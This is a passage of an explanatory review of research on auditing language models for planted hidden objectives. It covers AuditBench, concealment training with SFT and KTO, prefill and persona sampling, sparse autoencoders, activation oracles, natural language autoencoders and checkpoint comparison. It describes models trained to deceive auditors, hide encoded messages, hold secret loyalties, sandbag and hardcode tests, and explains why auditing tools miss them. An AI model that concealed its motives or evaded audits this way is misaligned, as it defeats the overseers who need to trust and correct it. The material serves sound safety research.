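Before the interrogation training, Claude could get the model to confess. Afterwards, the model confessed in almost none of 100 conversations, even when Claude could prefill the model's answers or already had descriptions of the biases. The success rates of user persona sampling and third-person sampling also fell almost to zero, although the training hadn't covered either technique.

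The researchers drew 100 samples from Llama with each persona method, and neither succeeded. If user persona sampling still worked 1.2% of the time, as it had on Haiku, 100 samples would contain no successes about 30% of the time, so this experiment could easily have missed it. Third-person sampling would have produced about eleven successes at its Haiku rate of 11.4%, so its failure reflects a real difference between the models. That difference shouldn't be attributed to Llama's size or capability, because the researchers had also trained the two models to conceal their motives in different ways.

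The white-box result was more encouraging. The researchers used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary chat conversations, not on the synthetic documents. One of the 20 most active features at the start of the assistant's answer responded whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The same feature also responded to the synthetic documents. The model seems to have linked all these behaviours internally.

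This is compatible with the failure of Bricken's agents with a similar kind of SAE, because finding a feature and understanding it are separate problems. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and to some text about machine learning. An auditor who looked it up would probably have taken it for a feature about chemistry or technology. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they knew which behaviours they had trained and had the documents to check it against. They ran no auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective. A strong auditor might have noticed that a "chemistry" feature kept firing on film recommendations and investigated further. Better auditors could gain more from white-box tools through inferences like this, but nobody tested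 that here.

### What changed besides the auditor

Taken at face value, the two rounds on the Haiku model suggest that white-box access helps stronger auditors more, assuming the human teams were stronger than the single agent. The human teams failed with API access but succeeded in three out of three attempts with weights and data. The agent's success rate rose from zero or near zero with conversation alone to 13% with the full set of tools.

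That comparison is too weak to support the conclusion. Both differences include the benefit of training data, which could explain much of each difference without any access to activations, as semantic search shows. The time spent also differed. Marks told VentureBeat that teams of people spend "a few days" on such audits, while Boyer puts an agent's run at three to eight hours. The human teams had several members and received one of the behaviours as a hint. Three wins out of three are too few to estimate a success rate precisely enough to compare with an agent's average.

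Running more agents and combining their work, a change in scaffolding alone, raised the result from 13% to 42%. An experiment that gave a newer model a better scaffold could therefore show a gain of the same size even if the newer model were no better at auditing. Anthropic had also used this game while developing its agents, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative, despite its precautions against overfitting.

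Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the Haiku target again in 2026 and found that agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without any training data. They used a different auditor model and scaffold, and they say their results are not directly comparable with Bricken's. They also changed the grading. They found that the earlier grader gave too little credit to reports that established the motive from the model's internals rather than its training data, so the 2025 success rates may understate what white-box tools achieved.

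## AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours and 13 sets of tools

The audits of the Haiku target and its Llama copy all concerned one hidden objective, so a tool's results may be due to some peculiarity of that objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four ways, making 56 models, and gave one AI auditor 13 sets of tools in turn. They kept the auditor, its budget and the grading the same, so differences in success come from the tools and the targets.

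The researchers later found an error in the data for one kind of concealment training and reran the experiment, so the latest version of the paper gives different figures from the March 2026 blog post that announced it.

### Fourteen behaviours, each trained in four ways

Each target is Llama 3.3 70B trained to play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company called Nexus Research. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One target favours Russia's geopolitical interests when the conversation turns to policy, and another hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

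Half the targets learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. This is close to what the invented engineer did for Halden Freight. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had caught PRISM-4 behaving this way. At this stage these targets saw only descriptions of the behaviour, not demonstrations, but they still displayed it when a system prompt told them they were PRISM-4.

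Many of these models then confessed when asked. In the March post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 9% of test prompts for transcript-trained models and 51% for document-trained ones. To teach concealment, the researchers had an automated interrogator extract confessions, sometimes by prefilling the answer, and had another model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. They trained half the target models to imitate the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the rest they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO worked better, cutting confessions in the March figures to about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones.

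The auditor is again the Haiku 4.5 agent. Its instructions say that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and list things that don't count, such as the model calling itself PRISM-4. They also encourage the auditor to submit close to its limit of ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the context automated auditors receive can affect what they elicit, so the success rates may depend partly on these instructions.

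### What each set of tools achieved

The agent could always chat with the target and write system prompts for it. Twelve of the 13 configurations added one more tool. In each configuration, the agent audited each of the 56 targets 16 times, for a total of 896 audits.

| Tool added to plain chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefill, user persona sampling or text completion, used by hand | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
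| Results of earlier Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefill | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

Plain chat did fairly well because an auditor can spot flattery or self-promotion in ordinary replies. Prefill, user persona sampling and text completion added nothing when the agent used them by hand, but with a scaffold they became the three best tools in the experiment. Haiku 4.5 writes the scaffold's prompts and is also the auditor, so the improvement doesn't come from a more capable model. Much of it probably comes from volume, since one call can return 100 replies and none of that text counts towards the auditor's 25,000-token limit. When the agent works by hand, every prompt it writes counts towards that limit.

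The gains were very uneven. On document-trained targets, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four groups of targets are equally large, the overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on transcript-trained targets. The tool probably works better on document-trained models because they learned the behaviour from raw documents, and text completion has them write more raw documents. An insider who tampers with post-training data is more likely to add example conversations, so the 31% figure is more relevant to that threat.

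White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, those trained on documents and then given SFT, where the five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success, against 40.2% for plain chat. On transcript-trained targets with SFT, the success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On the KTO-trained targets, white-box tools lowered the success rate.

The two strongest white-box tools were the activation oracle and a steering vector made from prefills. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. To make the steering vector, the researchers recorded the target's activations after an opening that invited a confession and after a bland one such as "I'd be happy to help with that", then took the difference. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave little benefit on any group of targets.

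### Two cases: AI regulation and praise for Anthropic

One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the target expresses when a user brings up specific legislation. On the document-trained target with SFT, the agent never found this in 16 runs of plain chat. It succeeded three times with the SAE, which returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent then asked about AI policy until the target showed a bias against regulating AI in particular. Prefill steering succeeded five times and the activation oracle 14 times, so white-box access helped here. Scaffolded user persona sampling succeeded in all 16 runs.

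The 22 successes on this behaviour, averaged over five white-box tools and 14 behaviours, account for about 2 of the 6.7 points by which white-box tools beat plain chat on this group. The researchers had also tuned their tools on this target and 11 others, for example by choosing how strictly to filter the SAE's features. The result is good evidence that an oracle can find a hidden behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often the same oracle would succeed on a target that wasn't used in its design.

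The researchers did not tune their tools on the other case, a behaviour they call contextual optimism. The target gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor using plain chat rarely thinks of posing as an Anthropic employee, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user persona sampling has the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself as staff of different AI companies and saw the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained target and all 16 on the transcript-trained one.

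This worked on the transcript-trained target, which is a little surprising because the researchers trained it only on the assistant's side of the conversations. It had apparently learned what its users were like without practising imitating them. The Halden model might likewise write messages from warehouse managers, and the auditor would then at least know to ask about freight.

The white-box tools may have failed because of the prompts they used. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations while the target processes 50 general questions, such as what it is not allowed to say. Few such questions would activate concepts related to Anthropic's staff. But the questions don't mention legislation either, and the oracle still found the bias against regulation. Filtering may partly explain the SAE's failure. To keep the output readable, the researchers had a language model discard groups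 of features that concerned an assistant's communication style, which might well include unusual enthusiasm.

### Secret loyalty

The behaviour closest to an insider's likely aim is the subtle preference for Russia's interests. The March post lists it among the behaviours that plain chat often fails to reveal. The paper's appendix plots each tool's success rate on it but doesn't give the figures.

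Even exact rates would support only rough comparisons. Each tool had 64 runs on this behaviour, 16 on each of four targets. If the runs were independent, the standard error at a success rate near 50% would be about 6 points, and two tools would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be clear. The runs are less informative than independent runs would be, because a tool that happens to suit one target will succeed on it repeatedly. The researchers also used secret loyalty as one of six behaviours for tuning, although only in the versions with SFT.

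The overall averages are a poor substitute because they give secret loyalty the same weight as flattery, so a tool can reach 58.0% while doing badly on loyalties. A developer worried about planted loyalties would need a benchmark with many loyalties that favour different principals and were planted in different ways.

### Why good evidence often didn't help the agent

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool without an agent. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and had Haiku 4.5 make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew the behaviour, judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

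Agents didn't use good tools often enough. They typically tried user persona sampling five to ten times and then went back to ordinary questions, even when instructed to use it often. A method that exposes the behaviour in only a few samples per hundred needs far more tries, and a scaffold supplies them.

Tools could also distract the agent from an approach that was already working, as the results with Petri show most clearly. Petri's transcripts helped the agent detect deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 with plain chat. But when the hidden behaviour was concern for animal welfare so strong that the target withholds information, the transcripts reduced the agent's success from 60 of 64 runs to 37. The agent relied on what Petri had found and explored less for itself.

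Honesty steering caused a similar problem. Steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its budget investigating those faults. The way the researchers made the vector may explain this. They used a single pair of answers from a fictional parenting adviser instructed to play down parents' worries. The adviser admits to this in one answer and denies having any such goal in the other. The difference between the two represents confessing to a bad purpose at least as much as it represents honesty, so adding it to a model with some other purpose, or none, could easily produce a false confession.

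The remaining reason is that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. For example, the SAE features about programming competitions did not make the agent suspect hardcoded test cases. Someone who knows the answer can see that the features are relevant, but an auditor has to get from "programming competitions" to one particular form of cheating when many other possibilities are open.

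### Whether a more capable agent would close the gap

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, though they did not test a stronger agent. Judging by their figures, the gap could narrow a great deal without any change in the white-box advantage.

A more persistent agent might match the scaffold's 58% while using text completion by hand. The best black-box rate would still be 58%, so the comparison with white-box tools would not change.

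An agent that was harder to distract would gain with both kinds of access. With honesty steering, it could gain 13 points just by ignoring the steered replies. It could also make better use of Petri's transcripts. Across user deference and animal welfare, the tested agent succeeded in 77 of 128 runs with plain chat and 78 of 128 with the transcripts, so on average the transcripts appear to make almost no difference. An agent that matched the better method on each behaviour would have succeeded in 101 of 128.

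If a stronger auditor helps white-box audits more than black-box ones, the most likely reason is that it forms better hypotheses, because white-box output tends to consist of clues, whereas a black-box reply may show the behaviour outright. However, the design of *AuditBench* limits this gain. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools take no input. The auditor can't choose which prompts to read activations from, and the oracle always receives the same question, although the main attraction of an oracle is that it can answer new ones. The scaffolded black-box tools do accept hints. If the experiment were rerun unchanged, a stronger auditor could direct the black-box tools better and interpret their results better, but with these three white-box tools it could only interpret the same output better. If black-box audits then gained more, that would be partly because of how the tools were built.

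Because the output is fixed, researchers could run an inexpensive test. They could save the output once and have a series of increasingly capable models each make ten guesses from it, as Haiku 4.5 did in the tests without an agent. If success rose steeply with capability, Haiku was missing clues in the output. If it stayed flat, improving white-box audits would require better tools.

### What training against confession did to white-box tools

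The gains from white-box tools disappeared on the KTO-trained targets, which surprised a commenter on LessWrong. The concealment training targeted only black-box questioning, so one might expect KTO to increase the white-box advantage.

The published rates imply that plain chat's success rate was only slightly lower on the KTO-trained targets (about 34%) than on the SFT-trained ones (about 37%). The training taught targets not to talk about their behaviour, but it also included examples that kept the behaviour strong, and an auditor can recognise flattery even if the target doesn't admit to it. Scaffolded text completion lost only four points on document-trained targets, although the smaller gains from scaffolding on transcript-trained targets largely disappeared.

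White-box tools may have lost more because the researchers took activations from the same 50 questions they used to measure confessions. When a document-trained model with weaker concealment training is asked about its secrets, it may start to represent its behaviour internally because it is partway to confessing. A tool that reads activations could detect this even if the final answer doesn't reveal it. KTO trains the model not to confess on these kinds of questions, so its activations may contain much less of what the tool needs.

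On this account, the model still contains the information. Text completion had an 82.6% success rate after KTO, which shows that the document-trained targets could still produce the information when they weren't answering as an assistant. A white-box tool that read activations while the target completed raw documents might have kept its advantage, but *AuditBench* didn't include one. This makes the result weaker evidence against white-box access in general.

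Another possible explanation is that the filters and thresholds suit SFT-trained targets better, because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 targets that had all received SFT. This could explain a loss of signal, and the agent's tendency to follow up misleading output could explain why success fell below that of plain chat. Retuning the tools on some KTO-trained targets and testing them on the rest would show how much of the loss was due to the settings.

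KTO improved concealment without making the model more capable, so its effect on white-box tools is only indirect evidence about stronger targets. White-box audits can also fail against active deception. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (February 2026), Daniels, Moodley and colleagues found that both black-box and white-box audits reached confident wrong answers.

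### Later work with the same targets

*AuditBench* used one auditor and one main base model, so it measures the size of the white-box advantage but not how that advantage changes with capability. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained targets from the smaller open model Qwen3-14B, but their main results come only from Llama. Later studies have used both sets of targets.

In the most informative follow-up, *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and added a new tool. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of weight changes that makes each of those models describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new target from the same base model and question the target. This counts as white-box access because it changes the target's weights. The agent succeeded in 59% of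 audits with the adapter, compared with 53% with the best black-box tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool.

The white-box advantage therefore went from −9 points to +6 with the same auditor, so the effect of new tools, like that of new scaffolds, could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better auditor. The +6 lead is itself uncertain because Shenoy and colleagues used the targets from before the KTO data was corrected. On the corrected targets, the best black-box tool reaches 58.0%, and the adapter might do better or worse than it did on the original ones.

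The adapter also has a high rate of false positives. It tends to make a target report one of the behaviours the adapter learned from, even when the target has none of them. For example, it produced claims of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) in 15.8% of responses from comparable *AuditBench* targets that weren't sandbagging. An agent with ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones can tolerate this, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release would need to investigate each false report.

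A better agent could get more from the adapter. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets (89%), but the agent succeeded in only 59% of its runs. A stronger agent probably couldn't make up the whole difference, because some of the correct descriptions may have been too rare to stand out among false ones.

Shenoy and colleagues also provide some evidence about the effect of the target's size. They trained separate adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on behaviours held out from training. The share of responses that correctly described the behaviour rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. This trend, which the main *AuditBench* results cannot show, fits the prediction that interpreters made from the target improve along with it.

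This does not yet show how the white-box advantage changes with capability, though. The black-box comparison used only a direct question, with no scaffolded sampling, and the held-out behaviours came from the same families as the training ones. The benefit also transferred poorly. On the Qwen3-14B versions of the *AuditBench* targets, adapters trained on five kinds of behaviour produced correct descriptions in only 10.0% of responses, and adding more kinds didn't help. It is unknown whether larger targets would also make better subjects if they had learned to conceal something.

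Another difficulty in comparing the Qwen targets with the Llama ones is that some Qwen targets did not differ clearly enough from plain Qwen3-14B to pass a screening. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of them for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, which tested whether a model with a hidden behaviour learns similar behaviour faster than an ordinary model does. Only seven passed, and secret loyalty was not among them. The method separated all seven from plain Qwen3-14B, but the paper did not compare it with other auditing tools.

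Neither follow-up replaced Haiku 4.5 with a stronger auditor. If the same training recipe produces a fainter behaviour in Qwen than in Llama, an auditor could do worse on Qwen, the smaller model, simply because the behaviour is harder to detect.

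## Natural language autoencoders: reading a hidden motive from activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question, unlike the activation oracle in *AuditBench*, which always received the same one. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that an AI auditor with an NLA sometimes found the hidden motive of the Haiku target from the 2025 auditing games, without access to the training data that had planted it. The result comes from one auditor and one target, and later papers question how trustworthy an NLA's text is.

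### Turning an activation into text and back

Building an NLA takes three copies of the target model. The researchers leave one copy unchanged, run it on ordinary text and record its activations at one layer. They adapt a second copy, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into text. A language model normally converts each input token into a vector before processing it. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and writes four or five short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the recorded one. It reads the passages, and a linear step turns its own activation into an estimate of the original activation.

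The training objective is to minimise the average squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's estimate of it from the text *z*. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small errors.

This doesn't work with plain copies, because the verbaliser has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers gave both models a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbaliser learned to produce Opus's answer from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the answer. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. Some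 early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text even as their reconstructions improved, because the squared error doesn't measure whether the text is readable or true.

Researchers measure the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the mean activation and E is the average over many activations. An NLA that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of that from guessing the mean, so the estimate is still about √0.3, or 55%, as far from the true activation as the mean is. A hidden objective that accounts for little of the variance could be missing from the text.

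The verbaliser and reconstructor might also have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. They also tested whether the texts were connected to the target's behaviour. In the text about the rhyming couplet, they changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the target's own activation. About half the time, the target then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

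NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned the language of the answer long before the model wrote anything in it, and in the Russian case before anything in the question plausibly hinted at Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The fault was an accident rather than a hidden objective, but it came from post-training data, which an insider could also tamper with.

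An auditor could have asked an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, but only after thinking of that possibility, and the question would have suggested an answer. An NLA explanation that mentions a sponsor while the invented Halden model compares carriers is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about sponsors.

### An audit without the training data

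The Haiku target exploits supposed biases of reward models and conceals why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because that model did not know the paper about the original game. To win, the auditor had to do more than list odd habits in its report. It had to establish that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on generic text, without the synthetic documents that had taught the target about the biases.

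According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the target to show a habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the texts it produced described the habit as a known reward model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

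At a success rate of 12% to 15%, a company would need about 19 to 24 independent runs for a 95% chance of at least one correct report. At 3%, it would need about 100.

The difference of at least 9 points may overstate the white-box advantage, because the auditor's black-box tool was conversation, not the scaffolded sampling that did best in *AuditBench*. On the same target, third-person sampling revealed the motive in 11.4% of samples, so an auditor with a scaffold for that method might well win more than 15% of the time. But an auditor who didn't know the answer might write less useful prompts than the researchers did, or fail to notice the samples that revealed the motive.

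Both halves of the NLA also started as copies of the target, so they began with what it had learned from the documents, and the NLA's texts sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA elicited knowledge the target already had. The target's activation may have contained the motive, or the verbaliser may have detected chocolate in an omelette and supplied the explanation from what it had retained of the documents. An auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned can use the text in either case, but the NLA would have read a motive from an activation only in the first.

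The differences between layers provide some evidence that the NLA's explanations depended on the activations. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the target, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If those NLAs also began as copies of the target, they started with the same knowledge of the documents, so the difference probably came from the activations. A more direct test would be to train an NLA from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, and run it on the target's activations.

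The choice of layer is another reason to expect worse results in a real audit, because the researchers here knew which layer to read. The NLAs they trained for ordinary Claude models read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which NLAs missed the motive in the Haiku target. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers at once, and in tests on the small open model Qwen3-8B it was better at picking up information from early layers. However, the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, so training may not reward the verbaliser for mentioning information found only in the others.

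Anthropic says the auditor's ability to work without the data matters because, in practice, the responsible data may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. The Haiku experiment doesn't test the second case, because the target was trained on documents that plainly described its motive. The Halden model was trained only on example conversations, so the Haiku result doesn't show whether an NLA would find its bias.

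### Why SAEs and search gave different results

The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. Auditors' reports cited SAE features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model bias in general. As in the 2025 audits by AI agents, the SAE was trained on generic text, which made it unlikely to learn that feature. A verbaliser can combine any words in its vocabulary, so it could write about "known reward model biases" even though its NLA training text contained none of the Oxford documents.

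NLAs mainly helped auditors connect a habit they had already seen to the cause it shared with the others. They did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that auditors found. A target writing an omelette recipe is unlikely to represent its habits for Python variables, so the auditor still has to think of prompts that bring out each habit. A stronger auditor could therefore do better with an NLA partly because it is better at prompting the target, and that skill would also raise black-box success.

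Auditors that could search only the pre-training data did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. They searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed misalignment starts in post-training and mostly searched there. An NLA raised their success rate.

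The gain from an NLA could shrink as auditors improve, because a more capable auditor might search all the data thoroughly. This applies only to auditors with access to the data. Without that access, an auditor has to find the motive by talking to the target or reading its activations, and the experiment doesn't show which method would improve faster as auditors become more capable.

There is little evidence yet on other hidden objectives. A LessWrong post, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, reports weak results on the *AuditBench* targets. Only one of its methods, questioning the target over several turns, gave an above-chance signal on targets with KTO training, the more effective kind of concealment training. KTO cut that method's score from 0.177 to 0.082. The experiment used the NLA as a classifier rather than as a tool for an agent, and an agent that could choose its own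 prompts might do considerably better.

### Three Claude models, but no controlled comparison of size

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored each on five tests with known answers. Some tests covered traits of the user, such as occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three NLAs, although some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The Opus NLA explained less variance than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but scored best on four of the five tests.

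The researchers warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison across sizes, because they chose each NLA's settings and training budget separately, for practical reasons. The results therefore don't establish that NLAs work better on more capable targets. The verbaliser is a copy of the target, so the Opus one may write better descriptions. Opus may also represent facts about its users more clearly than the Haiku models do. The lower FVE is hard to interpret because each FVE is relative to the variance of that model's own activations. A 500-token text may capture a smaller share of a larger model's activation even if it contains more useful information.

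The five tests provide little information about the white-box advantage either. The researchers expect that a language model given the full conversation would score high on all of them, so an auditor might learn just as much by reading the transcript. Only the audit of the Haiku 3.5 target tested whether an NLA could uncover a hidden objective that an auditor rarely found by other means. Opus 4.6 might be better at explaining such an objective or at keeping it out of a particular layer.

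Training an NLA for longer does not reliably improve it. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests rose dramatically in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but some then stayed flat or fell while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. Mentions of reward models in the output of the Haiku target's NLA also rose unevenly, with a spike about halfway through training that the researchers could not explain.

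### Cost per activation

Reading one activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Token use was probably not the main obstacle for the Haiku target, because its motive appeared most often at one predictable token. Reading that position in hundreds of conversations would take about as many tokens as reading every position in one short transcript. But an auditor can't assume that another target's motive will appear in the same place, and agents working on long tasks produce far more text than anyone could read at every position.

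One way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript would need about 156 descriptions and 78,000 tokens of output, down from five million. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made some information easier to detect and some harder. When Qwen had made up a result without disclosing it, wider windows made the fabrication easier to detect until they extended beyond the fabricated passage. Secret words became harder to recover because their traces were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. The Haiku target's motive was also most visible there, so averaging would probably dilute it too.

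A developer might also reduce training by using one NLA for several versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions but did not study it carefully. In a hidden-objective audit, however, an NLA trained from a clean version would not have the planted material in its own weights. It might therefore miss the motive if the success on the Haiku target depended on the verbaliser's memory.

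### True accounts and close false ones

NLA texts often contain invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the input text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They recommend reading for recurring themes and checking important conclusions by other methods.

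That advice works for the Haiku target, whose motive recurs as a theme across recipes, code and medical questions, but less well for a secret loyalty. An NLA might show that the Halden model promotes a freight company but name the wrong one, because the company's identity is a claim about an entity. An auditor could easily test several companies by conversation, but testing every politician or government that a model might favour would be harder.

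The Alignment Forum post also reports a test of how much an NLA depends on its warm start. The researchers asked Claude for false descriptions of texts and used them to warm-start an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one. But a Claude grader found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose figure had fallen from 21% during training. So an NLA can reconstruct activations well from text that is almost entirely false. These rates probably don't apply to Opus, whose NLA made far more accurate claims despite explaining less of the variance.

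A likely explanation is that the reconstructor needs only a small part of the text. The last passage usually describes the final token, and it tended to quote that token correctly even when the rest was invented. An NLA trained only on such passages reached an FVE of 0.67. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its text with false alternatives. The replacement noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto considers this a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. Even so, the score depended mostly on the gist of the text.

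In October 2026, two papers criticized NLAs more generally, arguing that an NLA's text can identify an activation without describing it accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the argument conceptually. For example, if an NLA writes that the Halden model is comparing freight carriers and intends to please a sponsor, the part about carriers may be enough to rebuild the activation. The part about the sponsor could then be false or missing without changing the score.

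In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction on another released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The experiment treated the NLA's own text for each conversation as the true account and compared it with rival accounts. An account won if the reconstructor's estimate from it was closer to the actual activation. The true account won all 320 comparisons against texts that the NLA had written for other conversations. It won only 60.2% against fluent rivals that changed a single claim, such as by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. The reconstructor was much more sensitive to wording than to truth. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the estimate and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, whereas a harmless paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees.

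Denamganaï attributes this to the training, which compares each estimate with one activation and never requires the text to rule out a competing account. Part of the failure may come from the experiment's assumption that the NLA's original text was true. If a claim was false, there was no reason to expect it to beat a different false claim. The experiment used one version of a small NLA and tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. It did not test claims about the target's motive, which might be easier or harder to distinguish.

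The audit result stands despite these criticisms. Sonnet 4.6 used the NLA for clues, which led to correct reports more often than its other tools did. The grader knew the target's real motive, but a company that didn't would have more trouble telling a correct report from a plausible mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the usual advice to verify NLA claims independently fails for commercial models, where auditors need it, because nobody knows those models' true objectives.

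That seems too pessimistic for many hidden objectives, which have to affect behaviour to do harm. If an NLA suggests that a model favours Halden, an auditor can change the carriers' names and prices and see whether the preference remains. The objection is stronger when the behaviour appears only under a rare trigger, or when two motives would produce the same behaviour in every test the auditor can think of. The paper proposes testing a sample of claims about motives by intervening on the activation, and treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. By that rule, an auditor using the Opus NLA should expect at least 36% of its broad claims about motives to be wrong.

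Better training can reduce some of these errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a language model judged the text, rewarding claims it could verify and penalising those it could disprove. This substantially improved accuracy, but using the judge throughout training made the text vague and hedged. The judge also cannot check claims about motives, so it gives no direct feedback on them. Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to distinguish true accounts from similar but false ones, which would require reliable examples of both.

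Dingeto would instead change the target, training it so that a simple classifier can read chosen information from its activations and check the NLA's claims. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, an independent classifier ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But developers have to choose the information in advance. They could choose topics such as sponsorship or political loyalty but can't list every objective an insider might plant.

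## Using the weights: comparing checkpoints and retraining the audited model

Besides reading its activations, a company auditing its own model can compare it with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the training it distrusts, and can train the model further to see how it responds. Both methods suit the insider case. If the hypothetical engineer added the Halden conversations during post-training, a checkpoint saved before then has no preference for Halden. The difference between the two models then includes the planted preference, along with everything legitimate that the company taught the model in between. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

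### What activation differences reveal

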